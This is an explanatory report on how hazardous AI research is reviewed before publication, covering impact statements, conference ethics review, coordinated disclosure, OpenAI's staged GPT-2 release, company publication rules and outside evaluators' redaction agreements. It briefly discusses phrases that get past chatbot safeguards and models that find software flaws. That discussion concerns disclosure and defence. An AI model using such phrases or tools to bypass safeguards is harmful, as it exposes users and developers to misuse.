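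To change the incentives, Prunkl and colleagues suggest prizes for good statements, advice from outside experts, and possibly rejecting papers whose statements are unsatisfactory. Rejection would make authors take the statements more seriously, but it would also add work for referees, and those at NeurIPS were already overstretched in 2020, with over 11,000 submissions. Referees would also need a shared standard for a satisfactory statement. Prunkl and colleagues warn that without one, decisions could vary widely, as they do among university ethics boards. Authors might also respond to the risk of rejection by writing longer statements without admitting anything more.

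Another commenter on Hullman's post objected that the people most likely to do harm ignore such requirements, while everyone else bears the burden. This is true of malicious researchers, but the requirement is mainly for people who mean well and don't stop to consider misuse, like many of those interviewed by Do and colleagues.

### More structured forms

If authors write vaguely when they can write anything, more specific questions might help. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, proposes a set of them in a risk sheet for research meant to make advanced AI safer. Authors explain how the work would reduce the risk of a catastrophe and whether it would also make AI systems more capable in general. NeurIPS's guidance lets authors skip the second question when their method is general, but the training group would have to answer it on the risk sheet.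 There appears to be no study of whether authors who fill in the sheet identify more hazards, or are more likely to change anything, than those who write an ordinary statement.

The little evidence on structured forms comes mainly from outside AI. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg with a British research funder, which required nanoscience applicants to submit a risk register listing possible effects on health, society and the environment, along with any ethical concerns. Most applicants listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed effects on the environment, and none addressed future effects on society, even though the instructions named both. In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their depth" because they did not know how to assess such effects. Those who considered the larger effects had brought specialists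 from other fields into their projects.

A more detailed form is not enough if the people filling it in do not know how to answer. But guidance does shape what authors write. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors in 2020 closely followed the four points suggested in the NeurIPS template. Prunkl and colleagues warn that guidance can produce boilerplate if it is very prescriptive and poor statements if it is very loose.

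Happe and Cito propose a checklist for papers on offensive agents that would ask authors to describe concrete ways someone could misuse the tool, then either reduce each harm or list it as unaddressed. Authors would also explain why they decided to publish, advise defenders, and consider how better models could change the risk. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that future models could make their agent more dangerous. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, already requires authors to list their mitigations or the risks that remain.

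A requirement like this is harder to satisfy with general remarks, because a referee can check whether the authors have named a measure. It would suit the software group and could replace the broad question on the NeurIPS checklist for any paper that releases a tool with an obvious misuse. Authors could still list measures that do little, and Happe and Cito expect many to meet the new security rules by documenting harms without reducing them.

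Conferences could test these forms experimentally. One of Hullman's commenters suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement and comparing the effects a year later. Those effects would be hard to measure, but it would be much easier to check whether authors restricted access to a model or warned the people at risk. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process every year, so it could give some authors the current checklist and others a list of specific questions about misuse and countermeasures.

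## Ethics review of flagged papers at AI and security conferences

A referee may notice a hazard that authors left out of their checklist. At the large AI conferences, referees can flag a paper for ethics review, and people recruited for that purpose then read it before the conference decides whether to accept it. The flag matters most when the authors have not recognised the danger.

### From the flag to the decision

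Suppose the software group submits its paper on a model that finds flaws in old programs to NeurIPS. Any of its referees can request an ethics review, and so can the area chair, who manages the discussion and recommends a decision. In its 2026 review form, NeurIPS lists eight kinds of major concern, including "safety and security". It tells referees to flag a paper only for a concern that would justify rejection if confirmed, and not to lower the paper's score for that concern before the ethics review.

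A referee who is already sure that a paper has a serious problem should skip the ethics reviewers and tell the area chair. NeurIPS gives two examples: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which its code of ethics forbids, and a paper that fails to discuss its dual-use implications. The second example is odd because a referee can only notice that a discussion of misuse is missing if they know the method could be misused, and a specialist would help most with judging that.

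The ethics reviewers are volunteers. In its call for reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to read up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July, a period that overlapped with ICML. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) describe a flag as a claim that the ethics reviewer should confirm or disprove. The reviewer also looks for concerns that the referee missed, considers whether the authors have done enough, and can suggest further measures. The authors do not have to eliminate the risk. An ethics reviewer might suggest that the software group offer its weights through managed access, and the group could reply before the decision.

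Ethics reviewers comment on a paper but cannot reject it. The referees and the area chair take these comments into account, and in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS says that when this has happened, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

According to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, ethics chairs at its conferences first check each flagged paper and send only those that need a full review to an ethics reviewer, usually one per paper. The first check is necessary because most referees who flag a paper give no reason. About 4% of all submissions have reached full review. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* for the 2025 conference set a 48-hour target for the first check.

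The ACL's recommendations are inconsistent about misuse. They list harmful applications among the issues an ethics reviewer can raise, but also suggest that ethics chairs consider only problems in how the authors carried out the research. A chair who followed that suggestion would have no reason to examine the software group's model, since the group harmed nobody while building it.

### What the conferences have counted

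In 2020, NeurIPS sent a flagged paper to its ethics advisers only if the technical reviews were strong. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* reports that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove a problematic dataset. NeurIPS did not allow rejection on ethical grounds alone until 2021, so the four rejected papers may have had other weaknesses.

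In 2021, NeurIPS sent all flagged papers for ethics review, including those it was unlikely to accept, because the organisers wanted to educate authors. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that referees flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). NeurIPS accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight met them. It rejected one because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

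The most recent counts NeurIPS appears to have published are for 2023. That year, referees flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.8%), including 107 in a separate track for datasets and benchmarks (NeurIPS, 2023). The table shows the concerns referees selected for main-track papers. One paper can count towards several rows.

| Concern | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 76 |
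| Privacy and security | 51 | 91 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 63 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 122 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 39 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 83 |
| Breach of the code of ethics | Not on the form | 53 |
| All flagged papers | 265 | 395 |

These figures do not show how many papers referees flagged for misuse or security hazards. The first row includes misuse, but the example on the 2021 form was human rights. The example for "privacy and security" was consent, so many of those flags probably concerned personal data. Even if every flag in these two rows concerned misuse or attacks, the total would be at most 103 papers in 2021 and 167 in 2023, or between 1% and 1.5% of submissions. By 2024 NeurIPS had made "safety and security" a separate category and grouped privacy with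 copyright and consent, so it could now publish a more useful figure.

Bengio and colleagues also list the problems that came up most often in 2021. Those closest to misuse were surveillance tools; systems that generate realistic fake text, faces or voices; and attacks on publicly deployed systems that researchers had not properly reported to the organisation responsible. The list does not mention malware or pathogens.

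Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, counted 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 (ICLR, 2026), so about 5.6% were flagged that year. The increase may mean that reviewers are more alert, that more papers are worrying, or that reviewers flag more papers by mistake.

### How reliably referees flag papers

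In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees to see how consistent its decisions were. Bengio and colleagues report that one committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they both flagged only three of the same papers. If one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a 13% chance that the other did too.

Mistaken flags explain part of this. Some referees flagged papers because the results were poorly presented, and others reported plagiarism, which a different process handles. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, they agreed that it had no ethical issue about 35% of the time and disagreed another 26% of the time. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the next year, 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. All 103 were among the 115 for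 which the referee had not selected a type of concern.

Late in the 2021 review, the organisers searched the submissions for datasets that their creators had withdrawn and for work on surveillance or generating faces and voices, and found papers that should have had an ethics review but that nobody had flagged. Such a search finds only the problems the organisers already have in mind, so nobody knows how many other papers the referees missed.

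### An illustrative calculation

When hazardous papers are rare, even fairly accurate referees produce mostly false flags. If 25 of a conference's 25,000 submissions are hazardous, and referees flag 80% of those and 2% of the rest, they catch 20 hazardous papers and wrongly flag about 500 others. Only about one flagged paper in 26 is then hazardous. These numbers are invented, but the submission total is realistic. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions that year.

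The next table changes one error rate at a time.

| Hazardous papers flagged | Other papers wrongly flagged | Hazardous papers caught | Hazardous papers missed | False flags (approx.) | Hazardous share of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 20 | 5 | 500 | 1 in 26 |
| 100% | 2% | 25 | 0 | 500 | 1 in 21 |
| 20% | 2% | 5 | 20 | 500 | 1 in 101 |
| 80% | 4% | 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 1 in 51 |
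| 80% | 0.5% | 20 | 5 | 125 | 1 in 7 |

Even if referees caught every hazardous paper, 20 out of 21 flags would still be false. Reducing the share of harmless papers flagged from 2% to 0.5% would help the ethics reviewers much more, but the referees would still miss five hazardous papers. A conference should therefore not judge its referees by the share of their flags that are correct, because they could raise that share by flagging only the most blatant cases.

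The 80% catch rate is probably too high. If referees had caught most of the problems and most flags had been correct, the two sets of committees in 2021 would probably not have disagreed so much about flagged papers. But the experiment covered all ethical concerns, and referees might agree more often about a paper with an obvious security hazard.

A second reading helps. If the ethics reviewers recognised 80% of the hazardous papers that reached them and correctly cleared 90% of the others, they would raise concerns about 16 hazardous papers and 50 harmless ones, so about one in four of their warnings would be right. But the two stages together would miss nine of the 25 hazardous papers, five at the first stage and four at the second.

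In this calculation, a flag counts as false if the paper is not hazardous, even if it has a real problem with consent or bias. Such flags are worthwhile for other reasons, but they take up the same volunteers' time.

### Reviewers' time and expertise

In 2021 NeurIPS assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. At that rate, the 520 flagged papers in the first row of the table would need 1,040 reviews, or 208 volunteers reading five papers each. With a false-flag rate of 4%, the conference would need about 400 volunteers. NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers in 2021 and 396 in 2023, so finding enough people seems possible.

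Finding people with the right knowledge is harder. Of the 105 reviewers in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias, which referees had flagged in 34 papers. Only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, which referees had flagged in 51 papers, and that category covers experts on consent as well as experts on hacking. The marginal risk of the software group's model depends on whether it finds flaws that existing tools miss, and an expert on consent may be unable to judge that.

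The ethics reviewers also had little time. The organisers had hoped that reviewers could rely on the passages authors cited in their checklists, but Bengio and colleagues report that it was hard to judge whether authors had considered the ethical issues without reading the whole paper.

Ordinary referees also need the expertise to spot risks, because ethics reviewers see few papers that nobody has flagged. NeurIPS's program chairs wrote in 2025 that existing referees may not be qualified to judge new topics, and that even experienced referees may struggle with some of them. A referee who knows a lot about training methods but nothing about virology could approve a biological model without realising there was anything to flag.

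Automated screening could reduce the workload, but *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges disagreed strongly with one another about misuse risk.

### What ethics reviewers ask for

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) studied papers and ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021. They found discussions of societal impact in 768 accepted papers, about a third of the total, and read a random sample of 231. They also read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers.

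Authors and ethics reviewers both focused more on naming harms than on reducing them. In the sample of impact statements, 33 (14%) mentioned malicious users, but only 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm and five (2%) reported having done so. In about half of the ethics reviews (49), reviewers recommended that the authors identify or discuss an issue, while in 26 they recommended steps to reduce harm. They suggested adding material in 64 reviews and removing something in only six, including one where they recommended deleting an example of an attack.

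A few ethics reviews commented on the paper's impact statement or its absence. One criticised authors for largely ignoring negative effects even though the conference had asked about them in its call for papers. But Liu and colleagues did not match the statements to the reviews by paper, so their study cannot show whether authors who wrote better statements had easier ethics reviews.

Some authors also excused their paper by writing that it had the same risks as the rest of its subfield and added no new ones. In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer likewise attributed a problem to a whole area of research. One wrote that misuse was no reason to reject a paper because it was not particular to that type of image generator. This argument about marginal risk is often correct for a single paper, but if reviewers accept it every time, a subfield can become much more dangerous without any one paper being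 responsible. Some reviewers still expected authors to explain how the general problem affected their own work.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and every reply accepted at least some of the suggestions. However, NeurIPS only checked for the changes in papers it had accepted conditionally. The sample also leaves out the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers, which are not public, and authors whose papers were about to be accepted had an incentive to agree with reviewers.

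### What authors change after a rejection

Nishi and colleagues studied how authors respond to ethics concerns once they no longer need to satisfy referees. They found 446 later public versions of ICLR papers that had been flagged and then rejected or withdrawn. In 217 of these, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they described or discussed it. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by adding a safety evaluation, removing personal identifiers or restricting access to data.

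The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while referees could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five referees had mentioned the ethical concern, so authors could treat it as one person's opinion. Just three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed, and they mostly described changes to the presentation. One said peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

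The 17% figure probably understates how responsive authors are. Many flags are mistaken, and authors who ignore a mistaken flag have done nothing wrong. If half of the flags were mistaken and all 76 changes were responses to the other half, about a third of the justified flags would have led to a real change. The study also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted and authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 groups may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

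Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require an ethics submission early in a project, while authors can still change their experiments. They also want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when resubmitting a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the concern still applies. At present, NeurIPS tells referees not to look for a paper's previous reviews, because doing so could reveal who wrote it. If ICLR flagged and rejected the software group's paper, the group could therefore submit it unchanged to NeurIPS, where the new referees might not notice the hazard.

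### Security conferences and coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers have argued about dangerous publications for longer than most AI researchers, because many of their papers describe attacks. At conferences such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), authors have to discuss ethics and explain how they disclosed any vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) they found.

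USENIX Security required an ethics section for its 2025 conference. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that the rule surprised many authors and that the rejection rate in the first submission cycle was over 20%, mainly because of missing ethics sections. No AI conference appears to have rejected papers on that scale for omitting a discussion of ethics. However, checking that a section exists is much easier than judging its quality. Several of the 20 security researchers interviewed for the study warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with authors having a language model write the section.

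Before the rule, most papers did not discuss ethics. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found a discussion of ethics in 143 of 416 papers at USENIX Security (34%) and 75 of 269 at IEEE S&P (28%). It also found that 118 of the USENIX Security papers (28%) and 54 of the IEEE S&P papers (20%) mentioned disclosing a vulnerability. Many security papers don't report a new vulnerability, so these low disclosure figures do not mean that the other authors failed to disclose flaws they had found.

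Some security conferences also have research ethics committees, which examine difficult cases. These committees focus largely on harm done during the research. In one well-known case, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, without asking for consent. According to Hantke and colleagues, the leading conferences still differ in their requirements, and some change them from year to year, so authors can have trouble knowing what a committee will accept.

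The most established way to handle a newly found vulnerability is coordinated disclosure. The researcher privately tells the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and they agree on a publication date. The maintainers use the time to write a fix and send it to users. The researcher then publishes the details so that others can learn from the flaw and check the fix. The deadline gives the maintainers a reason to act, and the delay protects users in the meantime.

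Disclosure before publication works because flawed software usually has an owner who can repair it. Publication does much less harm after the repair, although people who never update their devices remain exposed. The researcher loses only some time, so a conference can reasonably require disclosure without preventing publication. NeurIPS, in its code of ethics, also tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

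The software group could use coordinated disclosure for each flaw its model found, but not for the model itself, which would keep finding flaws in programs nobody had checked yet. No single maintainer could repair all of those programs, and there is no date after which the model would be harmless. The group could still run the model on the most widely used programs, report what it found, and wait for repairs before releasing anything. This would reduce the damage from an eventual release but not remove the hazard.

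Coordinated disclosure is even less useful to the group with the cheaper training method. The method works as intended, so there is nothing to repair, and the people who might misuse it could be training any model anywhere. Telling the leading AI companies first would give them a commercial advantage without protecting anyone in particular.

If researchers find a phrase that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, they can report it to the chatbot's company, which can try to block it. If the same phrase works on a model with public weights, the developer can release a safer version but cannot change copies already downloaded. An ethics reviewer who recommends disclosure should therefore check whether anyone can act on the warning.

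### How review can spread hazardous details

The referees, the area chair and, if someone flags the paper, the ethics reviewers all read a submission before anyone decides whether it is safe to publish. NeurIPS also lets authors submit up to 100 megabytes of code and data. It forbids everyone involved from sharing or using this material, but has to trust them to comply. These extra readers add little risk when a paper is already online as a preprint, but they add more when a group has deliberately kept its work private. Such a group could leave the most dangerous code out of its submission.

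The reviewing platform can also leak confidential information. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a vulnerability in OpenReview, the platform that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS use, and released the identities of authors, referees and area chairs for many submissions. ICLR then received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion. The leak exposed names rather than hazardous research, but referees may be less willing to flag a paper if they expect its authors to learn who they are.

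Even an accurate flag can create an attention hazard if the public can see it. NeurIPS therefore does not publicly label papers as flagged, and it publishes an ethics review only if the authors agree. ICLR publishes its reviews with the flags included. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged submissions by searching the public reviews for the ticked box, and someone looking for dangerous research could do the same. Many of those papers were flagged for other reasons, but that person would have only 2,498 submissions to sort through instead of 47,893.

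Open reviewing has benefits as well. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used AI to compare reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, and found the ICLR reviews about 6.5% more correct. The conferences differ in other ways, so openness may not be the cause.

ICLR's policy also limits what a rejection can achieve, because the conference publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones. If ICLR rejected the software group's paper as too dangerous, anyone could still read it on the conference's platform. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if the authors ask.

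## Review inside AI companies before results are published

A company can post a paper on its own website after a conference rejects it, or without submitting it to anyone. Funders have little influence over a company that pays for its own research. The American biology policy only encourages institutions without federal money to review their work, and Stanford's panel reviews only projects for which researchers seek a grant. China is an exception because its rules require companies to submit AI research that raises ethical risks to a review committee.

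AI companies submit some of their research to conferences, but they choose which results to submit, and the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) points out that some AI research bypasses peer review entirely. If the software group worked for an American AI company, it could train its model and release the weights without approval from any funder, journal or conference.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

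GPT-2, a language model, is an early and well-documented case of a company holding back its own research. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On familiar topics, about half of its samples were reasonable.

OpenAI published a technical paper on its language model GPT-2, along with code for generating text and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model from what it had published, but it hoped to limit who could do so at first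 and to give people time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published the technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners |
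| August | 774 million | Published a model-sharing agreement and a report on coordinating with other researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released a tool for detecting the model's text |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others would build something similar, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It also looked for signs of misuse and asked experts about uses it could not observe.

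Four universities and research centres studied the larger models. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. When researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10, the full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model. This argument about marginal risk only partly answers the original worry about deception at scale, because a model that is no more convincing could still be more useful to a spammer if it needs less human correction.

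Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write propaganda for four extremist positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The detection tool caught about 95% of the full model's text, while OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written posts. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would mislabel 1,000.

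By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. OpenAI gathered this evidence while the full model was unavailable to the public, so nobody can tell whether the staged release prevented misuse or whether there would have been little misuse anyway.

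### What critics said about the GPT-2 release

Some critics objected to how OpenAI announced its decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the release strategy "could have been much better" whether or not withholding the model was correct. It worried about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release the model, describes a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. That coverage may itself have created an attention hazard.

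VentureBeat reported that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the results because OpenAI had withheld the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model. It agreed with OpenAI that the discussion needed a wider range of experts, including people who knew the history of related fields.

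The delay did not stop other groups from building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2. None had publicly released a full-size version, and some, including Hugging Face, had adopted a similar staged approach. OpenAI said these conversations were difficult because they involved proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. Other developers had made larger models public by November, when OpenAI completed its own staged release, partly to provide a test case.

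Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased parts of a model secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, which left little time to study how people were using the service.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

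During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI began working with the Partnership on AI on publication norms. In May 2021, the Partnership on AI published six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should report what their work contributes and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing power it used. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research, for instance by holding seminars.
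- Research leaders should review possible consequences early in a project and commend people who identify harms.
- Conferences and journals should judge how well authors have considered the consequences, and set up a separate review by experts from several fields for risky papers.

The Partnership on AI suggests that authors discuss the additional capability their work provides, at a length proportional to the paper's contribution. Researchers reporting a small improvement could cite someone else's discussion of the general risks, so that hundreds of papers don't repeat the same paragraphs about, for example, surveillance. The Partnership acknowledges that authors could avoid the duty by playing down their contribution, and that even a small improvement can sometimes make a harmful technology practical enough to spread.

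They also warn reviewers not to judge a paper's danger only by the risks its authors admit, because that would reward authors for hiding the worst ones. Publishing a discussion of misuse could give criminals a plan to follow, so conferences might require authors to write the discussion but redact parts of it before publication.

Conferences have come closest to adopting the recommendations. NeurIPS has an author checklist and a separate ethics review, but it introduced both before the Partnership on AI published its advice, so neither is evidence that the advice had an effect. Few researchers habitually looked for harm even two years later, judging by interviews that Do and colleagues conducted. It is harder to judge what research leaders at companies have done. The Partnership asked them to discuss their review procedures publicly after finding that companies rarely disclosed the details.

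### What outsiders know about company review

Companies have their own reasons to review research before releasing it. The Partnership on AI mentions avoiding legal trouble, reassuring employees and showing regulators that the company was careful. But researchers may avoid a slow procedure, and talented young scientists may prefer an employer that lets them publish everything.

Most of what outsiders know about publication review at Google DeepMind comes from current and former staff. In 2023, Wasil and colleagues noted that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told *TIME* that the industry's culture of open publication might need to end. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new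 research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research elsewhere.

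DeepMind may have lost some staff because of the restrictions. Nolan reports that its share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki Data, which collected the figures, thinks the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Current and former staff also mentioned cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in competitors before they went public, so the effect of the rules alone is unclear.

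Wasil and colleagues report that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Neither company explained in these statements who decides whether a particular paper can be published.

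OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not appear to have published a current policy that explains who reviews their research papers, what criteria the reviewers use and how often they hold a paper back. Wasil and colleagues proposed that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams. The board would complete a questionnaire on catastrophic risks before the company published research or shared a model. This would add reviewers whose main job is not to produce papers or products, but they would still work for the company.

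### Why safety and commercial reasons are hard to separate

Suppose a company invents the training method that needs only a tenth of the text. If it publishes the method, competitors can catch up and malicious groups can train models more cheaply. A company that cares only about profit and one that cares only about safety might both keep the method secret. Both could cite safety as the reason, and outsiders couldn't judge how dangerous the method was without seeing it. The Partnership on AI warns that a company could use responsible publication as an excuse for protecting its intellectual property.

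Anthropic says it rarely publishes capabilities work for safety reasons. If faster progress by competitors makes AI more dangerous, secrecy serves safety, but it also protects Anthropic's business. Its motives may be sincere, but outsiders may have no way to verify them.

The way a company handles a withheld result offers some clues about why it withheld it. OpenAI shared the larger GPT-2 models with researchers who studied misuse, which makes sense if misuse was the concern. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo looks more commercial because it gives the company a head start. A method for designing toxins would be just as dangerous after six months. A delay can still improve safety if someone uses the time to fix a flaw. Withholding a paper about a product's weaknesses protects the company's reputation, but it may leave customers exposed unless the company fixes the weaknesses or warns them.

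Commercial interests can also favour publication. Wasil and colleagues note that papers help companies attract investors and talented researchers. A company may therefore publish freely without having concluded that its work is safe.

An AI-generated result in cryptography could bring the two motives into direct conflict. If a company's model found a fast way to break an encryption scheme that banks use, announcing it would be excellent advertising for the model, but safety would call for coordinated disclosure. That could be difficult because the scheme might be part of thousands of products and take years to replace. The Partnership on AI observes that it can be hard to find the right people to warn without revealing that a dangerous technology exists. In this case, even a rumour of an attack could prompt other mathematicians to look for it.

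The company might warn a government first, but an intelligence agency might prefer using the attack to having the weakness fixed. The company could eventually publish when it found the attack, when it warned the affected organisations, and what they had replaced before the announcement. Outsiders could then judge its decision without learning anything more about how the attack worked.

### What outside evaluators can publish

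In 2026, leading companies began giving outside evaluators much more access to unpublished information. These evaluators mainly assess models and the companies' claims about safety, so their work does not replace a review of research papers. But their contracts determine how much the public can learn about work a company keeps private.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, among other things. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. Readers cannot tell whether the report would have been different without that requirement.

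Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff in October, and they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes as covering certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training.

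A company that cannot veto a report may still be able to redact most of its key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which could be a safety reason, a commercial one or both.

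METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are a useful safeguard because they show readers where the gaps are. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which fits best.

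The arrangement left room for disagreement. On the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with a veto could have kept the second conclusion from the public.

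In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with embedded assessors. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay could give the company time to fix a security flaw that an assessor had found, but a warning could become useless if the delay is long, because the company might release the model, or replace it with a stronger one, before anyone outside can read the report.

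## Choices between full publication and secrecy

Anyone at a company, funder or journal who finds a hazard in unpublished research has several options, including redaction and delay. The table lists six, from the most open to the most secret.

| Decision | What it protects | What it costs in replication and defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Nothing directly, though defenders can learn from it | Nothing | Attackers use the material, and nobody can take it back |
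| Delay | People exposed to a weakness, while someone repairs it | Other scientists have to wait, and so do defenders whom nobody has told | Nobody finishes the repair, or another group publishes first |
| Remove details | The steps or data that would save an attacker the most work | Other scientists cannot repeat the work exactly | Experts work out the missing parts |
| Withhold code or weights | A working tool that unskilled people could use | Others must rebuild the tool to test it, which poorer defenders may be unable to afford | Someone rebuilds or leaks it |
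| Give managed access | The same material, while approved people can still use it | Applications take time, and some honest applicants fail | An approved user leaks the material, or an attacker passes the checks |
| Do not publish | The idea as well as the details | Nobody outside can check the result or prepare for the threat | Attackers make the same discovery and find defenders unprepared |

A reviewer can combine these decisions, but only the last one does much to reduce an idea hazard, and only for as long as everyone who knows the idea keeps it secret.

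### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

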